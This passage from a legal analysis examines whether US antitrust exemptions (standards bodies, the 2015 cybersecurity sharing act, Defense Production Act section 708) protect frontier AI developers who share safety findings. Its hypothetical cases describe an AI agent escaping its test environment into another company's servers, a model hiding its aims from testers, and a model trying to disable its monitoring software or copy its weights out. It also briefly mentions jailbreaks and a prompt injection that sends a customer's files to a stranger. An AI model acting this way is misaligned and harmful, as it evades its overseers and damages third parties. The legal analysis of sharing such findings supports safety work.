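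Abbott would also protect common testing methods, red-teaming protocols and shared categories for reporting incidents. His guidance could therefore cover much of what A, B and C want to do together. It could reassure them about enforcement by the agencies even without a formal contract, but only Congress can extend the limit on damages.

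## Can a standards body shelter the exchange?

A standards body can shelter some of the groundwork for an exchange, such as a common test or a form for reporting incidents, but it gives participating companies very little protection. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the Research and Production Act to standards bodies but expressly excluded their members.

Congress was worried about the standards bodies themselves. According to its findings in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, hundreds of non-profit organizations write technical standards with the help of thousands of volunteers. Plaintiffs could name these organizations as codefendants even when the claims against them had little chance of succeeding. Because the organizations had limited money for lawyers and nothing to gain from an antitrust violation, Congress feared they would cut back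 their work. Frontier developers can't easily make the same argument, because they can afford lawyers and might profit from a violation.

### What must a standards body do to qualify?

The 2004 Act covers an organization that develops or coordinates "voluntary consensus standards" through procedures with five attributes. Congress took the list from a 1998 White House budget office policy on how federal agencies use private standards. That policy defines only consensus, but the findings in the Act give a rough idea of what all five involve:

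- *Openness.* The body notifies everyone it knows a standard will affect and lets them take part. They can readily see the essential information about proposed and final standards.
- *Balance of interests.* No single group dominates the work.
- *Due process.* Participants can state a position and have the body consider it.
- *Appeal.* They can challenge a decision that goes against them.
- *Consensus.* Participants substantially agree on all material points after considering every objection, though they need not be unanimous.

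Most standards bodies already have rules of this kind, according to Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*.

The Act protects a qualifying body while it writes, revises or interprets a standard, and while it checks whether products meet that standard ("conformity assessment"). It does not protect price fixing or market division. It also does not protect exchanges between competitors about costs, sales, prices, marketing or distribution, unless they are reasonably required for the standard or for checking products against it.

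These exclusions are narrower than those for joint ventures, which also rule out agreements that restrict production. The difference makes sense because a safety standard often describes products companies should not make.

### Who gets the protection?

A qualifying body gets the same two main benefits as a research venture: the rule of reason and, after notification, the limit on damages.

A, B and C get neither benefit by joining. The Act's definition of a standards body excludes "the parties participating" in it. Under the U.S. Code, the limit on damages also does not change the liability of anyone who takes part directly, is not a full-time employee of the body, and is in a business that is likely to benefit directly. Both A and any engineer it sends to a committee meet all three conditions.

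Suppose a court finds that a committee wrote a standard to shut out a smaller developer, which lost $200 million as a result. The standards body would owe at most $200 million plus interest and legal fees, but A, B and C could owe $600 million.

### How companies have turned safety standards against competitors

Congress had good reason to protect only bodies with fair procedures. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, whose newer device included a time delay.

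One of McDonnell & Miller's vice presidents was also vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking the society whether a time delay was acceptable, and worded it to get a negative answer. The chairman then wrote the answer, and a society employee signed it without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the safety code. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

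The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers did in its name, even if they meant only to help an employer. The society was subject to treble damages even though it was a non-profit. The Court added that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety. An honest safety ruling by an AI standards body would therefore be easier to defend, but the body would need to check who wrote it and why.

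A sincere belief that a product is dangerous does not always protect companies from antitrust liability, as *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) shows. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic tubing for electrical wires wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve the tubing in its electrical code. There was a scientific basis for concern that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, but Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel tubing, also had a commercial reason to object. It and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and directed the voters by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

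The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic tubing was unsafe. It still found the company liable and awarded $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube argued that it was really lobbying governments, many of which adopt the code as law, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense. The Court said that antitrust law permits competitors to set standards together only on the understanding that the process will be nonpartisan. A standards body therefore needs "safeguards sufficient to prevent" members from biasing the process for commercial reasons.

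Frontier developers could face a similar claim. If employees of A, B and C held most of the votes on a committee, they might adopt a weapons-planning test that only very large companies could afford to run. D could sue, and the three companies' real fear of biological weapons would not be a complete defense. The companies' risk would be greater if they also agreed not to do business with developers that failed the test, because courts examine joint enforcement of a standard more strictly than agreement on its content.

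### How much balance is enough?

The case closest to AI testing ended without settling this question. In 2018 NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members. The organization's standard called for testers to tell software makers in advance how they would test a product. NSS Labs alleged that this let the makers prepare for the test, and that the makers had agreed to boycott testers who refused. An AI standard could raise the same problem if it let developers see an outside evaluator's test in advance.

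The organization said that the 2004 Act protected it from per se claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume this. Software makers could easily outvote testers, so the organization might not have balanced their interests. The Department also wanted the court to treat the protection as an affirmative defense, though it knew of no earlier decision on who bore the burden of proof. Baron and Larouche (2019) considered the Department's view of balance too narrow.

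In its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint on other grounds and let NSS Labs amend it. The court said only that the 2004 Act might raise factual issues. It noted that the standard focused on what information testers and makers must exchange and did not set a test method. A court might therefore hesitate to treat rules for exchanging dangerous capability findings as a technical standard. Law360 reported that NSS Labs dropped the case that December, saying the organization had taken steps to correct the alleged imbalance.

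The decision was more encouraging for companies that take part in standards work. The court found no case in which another court had applied the per se rule to similar standard-setting. It dismissed the per se claims because the standard contained a plausible reason why it would help competition. It also found nothing to suggest that ESET, a software maker that had voted against the standard, had joined a boycott. So A, B and C would probably be judged under the rule of reason under ordinary case law, but they would lack the limit on damages.

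Contreras (2019) argues in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* that the 2004 Act requires a body to prevent domination by one group but does not set quotas. The American National Standards Institute, a private organization that accredits standards bodies, has a stricter traditional test for safety standards. No interest group should make up more than a third of the members who decide, so a committee of eighteen could include at most six developers.

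However, balanced voting may not prevent industry from dominating. Contreras points out that at ASTM International, a large standards body with formal quotas, small expert groups made up mostly of industry representatives do much of the detailed work. This would be hard to avoid in AI, because the developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

### Would an AI industry body qualify?

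The Frontier Model Forum's present exchange almost certainly would not qualify it as a standards body. The Forum has piloted sharing only among its members, so a customer or startup has no evident right to take part or appeal, and the exchange is not a process for writing standards. The Forum could still draft a test and submit it to a more open body, which would then have to consider objections from others.

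The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan is a better candidate, because writing standards would be its main job. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought such a body might address safety concerns effectively under current law. Whether the 2004 Act would cover the authority depends on the authority's rules. If the three founders controlled the votes, it would have the imbalance the Justice Department objected to in the NSS Labs case. It would have a much better claim to protection if smaller developers, business customers, independent researchers and insurers had real influence.

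A consortium convened by a government agency would not qualify automatically, because qualification under the Act depends on how a body makes decisions, not on who convened it. Such a consortium might achieve balance more easily, since an agency has less reason than a developer to keep critics out. If the agency wrote the standard itself, it would hardly need the Act, because Congress found that standards from government entities are generally not open to antitrust challenge.

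The Act also covers international organizations, so an international committee on AI could qualify if it followed the five procedures. But a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or an international body would not make an exchange lawful just by recommending it. If a voluntary standard advised developers to send incident reports to their competitors, A could cite it as evidence of good practice, but A's message would still be subject to ordinary antitrust law.

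### Can an open process handle dangerous details?

Openness has drawbacks here. Publishing a weapons-planning test could help an attacker, and developers could train their models to do well on that test, making its results less useful.

As a compromise, the body could publish the method, the scoring rules and the danger threshold but keep the questions secret. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the Act. Congress described openness as ready access to "essential information" about a standard, and if D's model fails, D could argue that the questions are essential. The body could reply that D has everything it needs to understand and challenge the standard. Its case would be stronger if experts with no stake in the result could inspect the questions and hear any appeal from D.

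A secret finding is harder to fit into the standards process than a secret question. A standards committee has to hear from interested outsiders, but A may want only a few security staff at B and C to know how its agent escaped. The committee also needs time to consider objections and appeals, so it is a poor channel for an urgent warning.

### What could the body do in the three test cases?

Even if an AI standards body meets all five requirements and has notified the government, the Act protects only the body itself, and only when it performs the tasks below.

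| Task | Is it standards development? |
|---|---|
| Write a common test for weapons planning | Yes |
| Define how severe an incident must be before developers report it | Yes |
| Design a form for incident reports | Probably |
| Test A's model against the standard | Yes, as conformity assessment |
| Tell B and C that A's model failed | Doubtful |
| Pass on A's warning about an escaped agent | Almost certainly not |
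| Recommend against a faulty training method | Yes, if the recommendation is part of a voluntary standard |

The standards body could do nearly everything with the *evaluation result* except share it. Felstead asks whether an outside auditor hired by several developers could count as a standards body. Under the proposal he discusses, the auditor would test each developer's models and notify the others when one failed. The testing fits the Act if the auditor applies a qualifying standard, but the notification fits less well because the auditor can check A's model without telling B and C the result. Even if a court accepted the auditor as a standards body, A, B and C would remain exposed to antitrust liability.

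If A's agent escaped through a gap that the current standard ignores, A could describe the gap to the committee and propose a revision. The Act would protect the body while it considered the proposal. But B and C need to know about the escape long before the committee votes, so A would have to warn them separately.

A standards body could help most with the *misalignment finding*. If an open committee hears objections and then recommends against the faulty training method, its recommendation is easier to defend than a private agreement to abandon the method, provided that each developer remains free to ignore the recommendation. The committee would need evidence that the method causes deception, since a company that sells tools for it might allege that competitors had rigged the vote. Other researchers would need to be able to check A's finding, so A might have to disclose more about its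 training than it would in a private warning.

Developers could therefore share findings under a joint research contract, which can limit the damages they owe, and set common tests and forms through a standards body. They should keep the two activities separate. If a developer shares a finding during standards work and a court later holds that work unlawful, a plaintiff could argue that the developer took part as a member of the standards body and should pay treble damages.

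## Does cybersecurity information-sharing law cover findings about AI models?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 act) exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain information about threats to computer systems. They need no contract, filing or government approval. Congress wrote the exemption with hackers in mind, so it probably covers most of what A would say about its escaped agent, but not the biological weapons result. It covers the misalignment finding only in unusual circumstances. The exemption will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

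### From the Year 2000 problem to the 2015 act

An early model for the exemption dealt with a fault that involved no attacker. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information to help correct or avoid such failures. The Act also exempted agreements on how to respond, as long as the companies did not fix prices or output, divide a market or boycott anyone. This exemption ended in July 2001.

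Companies that shared information about cyberattacks had no similar exemption in April 2014. That month, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement, which the Department later applied to TruSTAR, that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. But the statement, like a business review letter, did not bind private plaintiffs or the states. According to Just Security, enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed the 2015 act 20 months later.

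Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that, besides addressing antitrust concerns, the act limits other kinds of liability and exempts shared information from public-records laws. The government wanted companies to share more information about attacks with it and with each other.

Just Security argues that the antitrust exemption made the law much clearer, though it may not have greatly changed what companies could lawfully do. This seems right, since the agencies had already said that most such sharing was lawful. An in-house lawyer can check a message against a statutory definition much faster than predict how a court would weigh its effects on competition.

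### What the exemption requires

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private entities may exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". They may also help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The meanings of the main terms come from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) and, for private entities, the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security*. In simplified form, they are:

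| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Private entity | A person, company or non-profit, including its employees, but not a foreign power |
| Cybersecurity threat | An action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information |
| Security control | A safeguard against such efforts |
| Security vulnerability | Any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could make it easier to defeat a security control |
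| Cyber threat indicator | Information necessary to describe or identify a vulnerability, a way to exploit one, the harm from an incident, or certain other features of a threat |
| Defensive measure | A technique or device that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, without damaging or breaking into anyone else's system |
| Cybersecurity purpose | Protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability |

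A, B, C and the Frontier Model Forum are all private entities. Their employees count too, so a researcher who calls a friend at B about an attack can qualify for the exemption. The Research and Production Act probably would not protect the same call, because it requires a contract.

The word "necessary" in the definition of an indicator excludes most commercial detail. A developer can usually describe a security flaw without saying when the affected model will go on sale.

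When A shares an indicator, it must also protect the information against unauthorized access and remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. It can keep relevant details, such as the name on an account that an attacker used. B must obey any lawful limits that A places on the information, so A could require B to use a warning only for security, as the Forum's members have already promised each other.

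Under section 1507(e), the act does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. A release date would almost certainly count as a plan for future competition, and the stage of a model's training might too.

The effect on state law is less clear, but a state antitrust claim about a genuine indicator would probably fail. The act's definition of "antitrust laws" includes state antitrust law only as far as it is "consistent with" federal law. Read literally, this could leave out the stricter state laws that developers have most reason to fear. But the act also overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorizes, and it allows sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law". *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls these two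 provisions critical to giving companies the assurance they needed.

No court appears to have decided whether the 2015 act covers a finding about an AI model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that courts should read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so developers should be careful about relying on a creative interpretation of the act.

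### Can a model be the source of a threat?

In the second test case, the *incident*, A's agent left its test environment and entered another company's servers. The definition of a threat refers to an "unauthorized effort" but doesn't require a human attacker. An agent that searches for a way into a server and then uses it is making an effort in the ordinary sense, even though Congress was presumably thinking of people when it wrote the phrase.

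A has a second argument that does not depend on this question. The weakness that let the agent into the servers is a security vulnerability whoever exploits it. A human attacker could use it too, so telling B and C about it helps them prevent an ordinary cyberattack. The same argument applies to the gap in A's own test environment.

The exemption should therefore cover an account of how the agent escaped, how it broke into other systems and what harm it did. It would probably have covered a similar account of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the act was in force then. It would not cover unrelated facts about the agent, such as the customers A hoped to sell it to.

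A still has two practical problems. First, the servers belong to someone else, so A should normally warn their owner before describing the weakness to competitors. Second, the act's liability protection covers sharing information about the break-in, not the break-in itself, so the owner could still sue A over it.

The exemption is also limited to computer security incidents. If A's model had persuaded a user to take a dangerous drug, A could not rely on the 2015 act's exemption to tell B and C about it.

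### Stolen weights and jailbreaks

The theft of model weights is an easier case. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of it. Stealing them from A's servers is an attack on confidential information, and the definition of an indicator expressly includes a description of what the attackers took. A could tell B and C how the thieves got in, which servers they used and which files they copied. If the files belonged to an unreleased model, A should describe that model only as far as necessary.

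Jailbreaks are harder to classify, though the Forum's members already share collections of them. The act concerns safeguards that protect computer systems and information, and only some jailbreaks defeat such a safeguard. If a prompt hidden in a web page causes B's agent to send a customer's files to a stranger, that is a familiar kind of security flaw, and A can warn B about it under the exemption.

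A jailbreak prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent differs from a typical security breach because the system still works and no private data has leaked. Federal information-security law describes integrity as protection against improper modification or destruction of information, and a prompt normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. This weakens the argument that a jailbreak harms the system's integrity by making it do something its owner forbids.

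Many jailbreaks work for more than one purpose. If the same prompt also gets the model to write code for breaking into a bank's computers, A has a much better claim to the exemption, because the jailbreak could lead to an attack on a computer system. A should explain this in its message to B and C.

### Does the act cover adversarial distillation?

The evidence that companies would share to detect distillation looks much like ordinary cyber threat information. It is less clear whether distillation is a cybersecurity threat at all, because a distiller asks a model questions and keeps the answers, as an ordinary customer might.

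If the distiller uses stolen passwords, the unauthorized access is a threat regardless of what the distiller does with the answers. If it opens accounts under false names, A would have to argue that the distiller is making an unauthorized effort to extract confidential information about how the model works. A court might accept this, especially if the distiller had tricked the model into revealing reasoning that A normally hides. But it might instead decide that answers A sells to the public are not confidential.

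The definition of a threat also excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licensing agreement. This probably excludes less distillation than it seems to. A distiller that buys access under a business contract has not violated a consumer term, and one that uses false identities or stolen credit cards has done more than break its contract. The exclusion would more clearly apply to a student who subscribes to a chatbot in her own name and trains a small model on its answers. Distillation that falls outside the exclusion must still meet the rest of the definition.

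Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI. He also said Congress should "absolutely" add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

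Frontier developers do not seem to have found the argument reassuring enough. The act was in force in June 2026, when Meserole told Congress that Forum members were cautious about distillation. He also wrote in his testimony that clearer guidance on it would be especially valuable.

The exemption would be less useful for a joint response to distillation. It covers exchanges of information and assistance but, unlike the 1998 act, does not mention agreements. If A, B and C agreed to ban every account on a shared list, a legitimate customer listed by mistake could call the ban a boycott. The list might also look like a customer list if it included many ordinary accounts. A should list only the accounts it has reason to suspect, and B and C should each decide alone what to do about them.

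### Is a capability a threat before anyone uses it?

Suppose A's *evaluation result* concerned hacking instead of biological weapons. A's unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in web browsers, much as Claude Mythos could, but nobody outside A has used it. A wants to tell B and C what the model can do.

The flaws themselves are clearly indicators. A vulnerability counts even if nobody has exploited it. A method of defeating a security control also counts, so A could share both a flaw the model discovered and the technique it used to exploit that flaw.

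It is less clear that the exemption covers sharing the model's score. The law defines a threat as an "action", and an ability to hack is not an action until someone uses it. A score of 90% on a set of hacking problems also doesn't identify any particular vulnerability or method of attack. A's better argument relies on the part of the exemption that covers assistance in preventing a threat. If B runs A's test and discovers that its own model has the same ability, B can add safeguards before criminals use that model to attack someone. This argument is strongest for sharing the test itself, but it also supports sharing the score if B needs it to interpret its own results.

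Almost any fact about a capable model could help somebody prevent an attack, so a court would probably limit this argument to facts more closely connected to an identifiable kind of attack. Sharing the model's stage of training would be especially hard to justify, because A can usually describe the danger without it and it may reveal A's competitive plans.

### Biological capability

The 2015 act almost certainly does not cover the evaluation result in the first test case, which concerns biological weapons. A's purpose in sharing the result would be to prevent harm to people, not computer systems, and the act's definition of a cybersecurity purpose does not include that.

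Describing the safeguard that blocks weapons advice as a security control would probably not bring A's result within the act, because the test score measures how much the model helps a novice, not how someone might get past the safeguard. Even if a court accepted that a particular jailbreak was an indicator, A could share the jailbreak without sharing the score.

The result might be partly relevant to cybersecurity if the model helped the novice break into a laboratory's computers to steal a dangerous DNA sequence. The exemption could then cover the break-in method, but not the biological advice that followed. If A wants to share both, it should send them in separate messages so that its lawyers can show which protection applies to each.

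A Just Security article says that the 2015 act, with its focus on traditional cybersecurity, "does not cover the current set of risks". That is right about biological weapons, but the act fits an escaped AI agent or stolen model weights better than the article suggests. The Schiff-Banks bill, which the article supports, follows the act's approach but names biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

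### Misalignment findings

It is less clear whether the act covers the *misalignment finding*, because the act defines a vulnerability broadly. A tendency to hide aims from testers is an attribute of software, and the training method that caused it could be called a "process". A could argue that both are vulnerabilities.

To succeed, A would have to show that the hidden behavior could make it easier to defeat a security control. An honesty test may not be such a control, since it may be meant to check whether the model gives users good advice. If the model merely concealed a tendency to flatter people, the act would not apply.

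The answer could change if A discovered what the model was hiding. Suppose the model had been trying to disable the software that monitors it or copy its weights to an outside server. Those actions threaten the security of A's systems, so A could probably describe how the model attempted them and how to prevent them. A could also share the faulty training step if B and C needed that information to prevent the same attack. In the test case, A knows only that the model hides its aims, so A should not rely on the exemption.

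The exemption might also apply if an outsider caused the problem. An attacker who plants harmful examples in A's training data has interfered with A's information without permission. A could warn B and C about the planted data even if the resulting behavior looked exactly like accidental misalignment.

The 1998 act would be a better model for accidental misalignment. Congress identified a specific technical fault and let companies help each other fix it, whether or not anyone might exploit it. But the Year 2000 problem was much easier to define than misalignment. A statute would need to describe misalignment precisely enough that companies could not use the law to justify exchanging every detail of how they train their models.

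### Is the act still in force?

The 2015 act is in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. It originally ran for ten years and lapsed after September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in a funding bill on November 12. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), it lapsed again after January 30, 2026, until the president signed another extension on February 3.

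That extension lasted until September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its draft of the next temporary funding bill. According to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), the bill that passed the House moved the expiry date to December 11. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) confirmed in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the protections were still in place.

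Information exchanged while the act is in force remains protected after the act expires. The U.S. Code's *Effective period* keeps the act's provisions in effect for actions authorized before it expired and for information that companies obtained through them. If A warned B about an attack on December 10, the exemption would still apply to a lawsuit filed in 2030, and B could keep using the warning after the act expired. But if the act had lapsed by December 12, B could not count on the same protection for new information it sent A that day.

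Congress might restore that protection later. Wiley Rein describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025. The statute's wording gives this view some support because Congress only replaced the old end date, so the stated period now runs continuously from December 2015, with no exception for the weeks when the act had lapsed.

It is less certain that a court would apply the exemption to an exchange made during a gap. Courts usually want a clear instruction from Congress before they apply a law to past conduct, especially if doing so would take away someone's right to sue. Roll Call reports that Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have expressly extended the liability protections to the 2025 lapse. This suggests he did not want companies to rely on an inference from the dates.

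A developer that shares during a gap should therefore assume that ordinary antitrust law applies. The legal risk of sharing a technical warning about an attack would still be low, and the agencies' 2014 policy statement would make a federal case unlikely. But the developer would lack the exemption that could end a private lawsuit early.

### Will Congress renew it?

Business groups want a ten-year renewal and hope to add it to the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants any renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Peters has accused him of confusing the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency,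 which has the same initials. Paul will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, too late to prevent a lapse in December.

Renewing the act unchanged would leave the questions about AI unanswered. The House Rules Committee (2025) received a proposed amendment that would add a definition of artificial intelligence to the act. That definition alone would not broaden the antitrust exemption, because a finding would still have to qualify as an indicator, a defensive measure or assistance with a cybersecurity threat. Daniel recommends a medium-term renewal of the present act to give Congress time to add the kinds of information that AI companies will need to share.

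The short extensions do not seem to have harmed established exchanges much. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting or expanding. The effect on new organizations matters more for frontier developers because their exchange is new. A lawyer setting up a long-term program has little reason to base it on a law that may soon expire.

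### Do AI security sharing centers help?

In many industries, an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects cybersecurity warnings from companies and passes them on. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar center for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It is unclear whether that center has begun work.

A, B and C do not need to wait for a center, because the 2015 act protects direct exchanges between companies. A center could still help by removing A's name from a warning, checking it for personal data and commercial details, and reaching smaller developers that do not belong to the Forum. It could also warn hospitals or power companies about a model that attackers might use against them.

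The Frontier Model Forum already performs some of these functions for its six members. Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements the existing centers and policymakers should adapt existing channels to AI instead of creating entirely new ones. His organization would benefit from that approach, but he reasonably argues that companies share more readily with people they already trust.

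Federal law also recognizes a looser kind of group, the information sharing and analysis organization, which can be an informal collaboration if its purposes include sharing information about the security of critical infrastructure. The Forum might qualify for some of its work on cyberattacks. But qualifying would not broaden the antitrust exemption, which depends on what the companies exchange and why. The 2015 act would still not cover A's biological weapons result if A sent it through an AI security center.

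## Does it help if a government runs or requires the exchange?

Government involvement helps most when Congress has given it legal effect. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, federal officials can approve an agreement between competitors, and companies that follow it get a defense to antitrust claims. A law that requires a developer to disclose a finding also protects that developer in practice, because it is obeying the law and not agreeing to anything with its rivals. Companies get no defense when officials merely encourage them to talk.

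| What the government does | Do the companies get an antitrust defense? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An agency receives A's finding and warns B and C | No, but they may not need one | A plaintiff claims that the companies agreed to use the agency as a go-between |
| A law requires A to disclose the finding | No, but they rarely need one | A tells its competitors more than the law requires |
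| An agency convenes A, B and C | Only if it follows a statute such as section 708 | The companies go beyond the approved agreement |
| Officials encourage the companies to talk | No | Ordinary antitrust law applies to the whole exchange |

### Official encouragement and the White House accord

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to raise its price. They argued that federal officials had known about the program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for approving such programs and the companies had not used it.

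This matters for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards.

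The accord does not appear to mention antitrust law or to require the companies to exchange findings. It creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A meeting under the accord therefore has the same legal status as one the companies arranged themselves, and a plaintiff could cite the accord as proof that they had agreed to meet.

The accord probably makes a federal lawsuit less likely, since the Justice Department would be reluctant to sue companies for attending meetings that the president had endorsed. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Department cited the accord in guidance issued on December 3. But that guidance does not appear to address antitrust either, and neither document binds private plaintiffs or the states.

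### Petitioning and implied immunity

Courts have developed two doctrines that sometimes protect companies when the government is involved. The first lets competitors jointly ask the government to act, even in ways that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established it in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about railroads that campaigned for laws that would harm trucking companies. A, B and C could therefore go to Congress together, describe the misalignment finding and ask for a ban on the faulty training method. The doctrine would not protect a private agreement to abandon the method while they waited for an answer, or an exchange of release dates while they drafted the request.

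The second doctrine, implied immunity, applies when federal regulation clearly conflicts with antitrust law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of conspiring over the sale of newly listed shares. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claims, partly because the securities regulator had authority over the conduct, was using it, and might have given the banks instructions that differed from an antitrust court's. Frontier developers could not make this argument today, because no federal agency regulates what they tell each other about dangerous models. In its December guidance, the Justice Department also disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI.

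### How a section 708 agreement works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 708 originally gave companies broad immunity for what they did at the president's request, and the government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some with makers of tanks and artillery shells (White & Case, 2020). In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense that companies must prove in court. The FTC cites the example of an agreement to make ships available to the military in an emergency.

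The U.S. Code sets out the main steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that current conditions could directly threaten national defense or the programs that prepare for it. An official must normally consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to do so.
2. The official, known as the sponsor, chairs meetings to write the agreement. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman take part. The sponsor gives seven days' public notice of each meeting and keeps a verbatim transcript.
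3. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds in writing that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or with none.

The agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it. They can also change or end it at any time, but the companies keep their defense for what they did before then.

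The defense applies to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It protects companies both when they negotiate the agreement and when they carry it out. To use it, a developer must prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct was within the agreement's scope, and that the government actively supervised the agreement. The developer loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Unlike a business review letter or the Research and Production Act, this defense can defeat a private claim completely.

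Day-to-day exchange is more cumbersome. The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981) require the sponsor to call or approve every meeting in advance and a federal employee to attend. The companies must keep their related communications for five years and let officials inspect them.

However, the regulations let one company meet the sponsor without following the usual meeting rules if the meeting is only to deliver or exchange information. The Attorney General, the FTC's chairman and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must promptly receive a copy. A could therefore give its warning to the sponsor on a Saturday night, and the sponsor could pass it on to B and C separately.

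The sponsor can also close meetings and withhold records to protect classified information or trade secrets. This should cover A's training method, and its weapons-planning test if the government classifies it.

Section 708 is in force and has no expiration date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it as one of four permanent sections of the Act. The temporary funding law signed in September extended the rest of the Act only to December 11, 2026. If Congress doesn't renew it, the Act's definition of "national defense" will also lapse, which might make a new section 708 finding easier to challenge.

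### The pandemic agreement of 2020

The federal government used section 708 outside the defense industry during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump delegated his section 708 authority over the pandemic response to the secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security. FEMA, which is part of Homeland Security, became the agreement's sponsor and held a public meeting in May. The agreement took effect on August 17.

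The agreement allowed competing manufacturers and distributors to cooperate on medical supplies, but it restricted their use of competitively sensitive information to the agreement's purposes. The companies also needed a separate "plan of action" for each kind of product. FEMA did not complete the first, for protective equipment such as masks, until December.

The government took almost five months to put the agreement in place during a national emergency, whereas the medical suppliers that asked for a business review letter waited five days. Section 708 would help A only if the agreement, like a research contract, already existed when A made its discovery.

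### Could AI findings meet the conditions?

The first condition, a possible threat to national defense, is probably easy to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the Act's definition of national defense includes preparing for and responding to national emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A model that helps a novice plan a biological weapon seems at least as relevant to national defense. The definition also covers protecting critical infrastructure, which an escaped AI agent could attack.

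The misalignment case is harder to connect to national defense, because a model that hides its aims may not have harmed anyone. But the president does not have to make a separate finding for every message. One finding about dangerous frontier models in general could support an agreement covering all three test cases.

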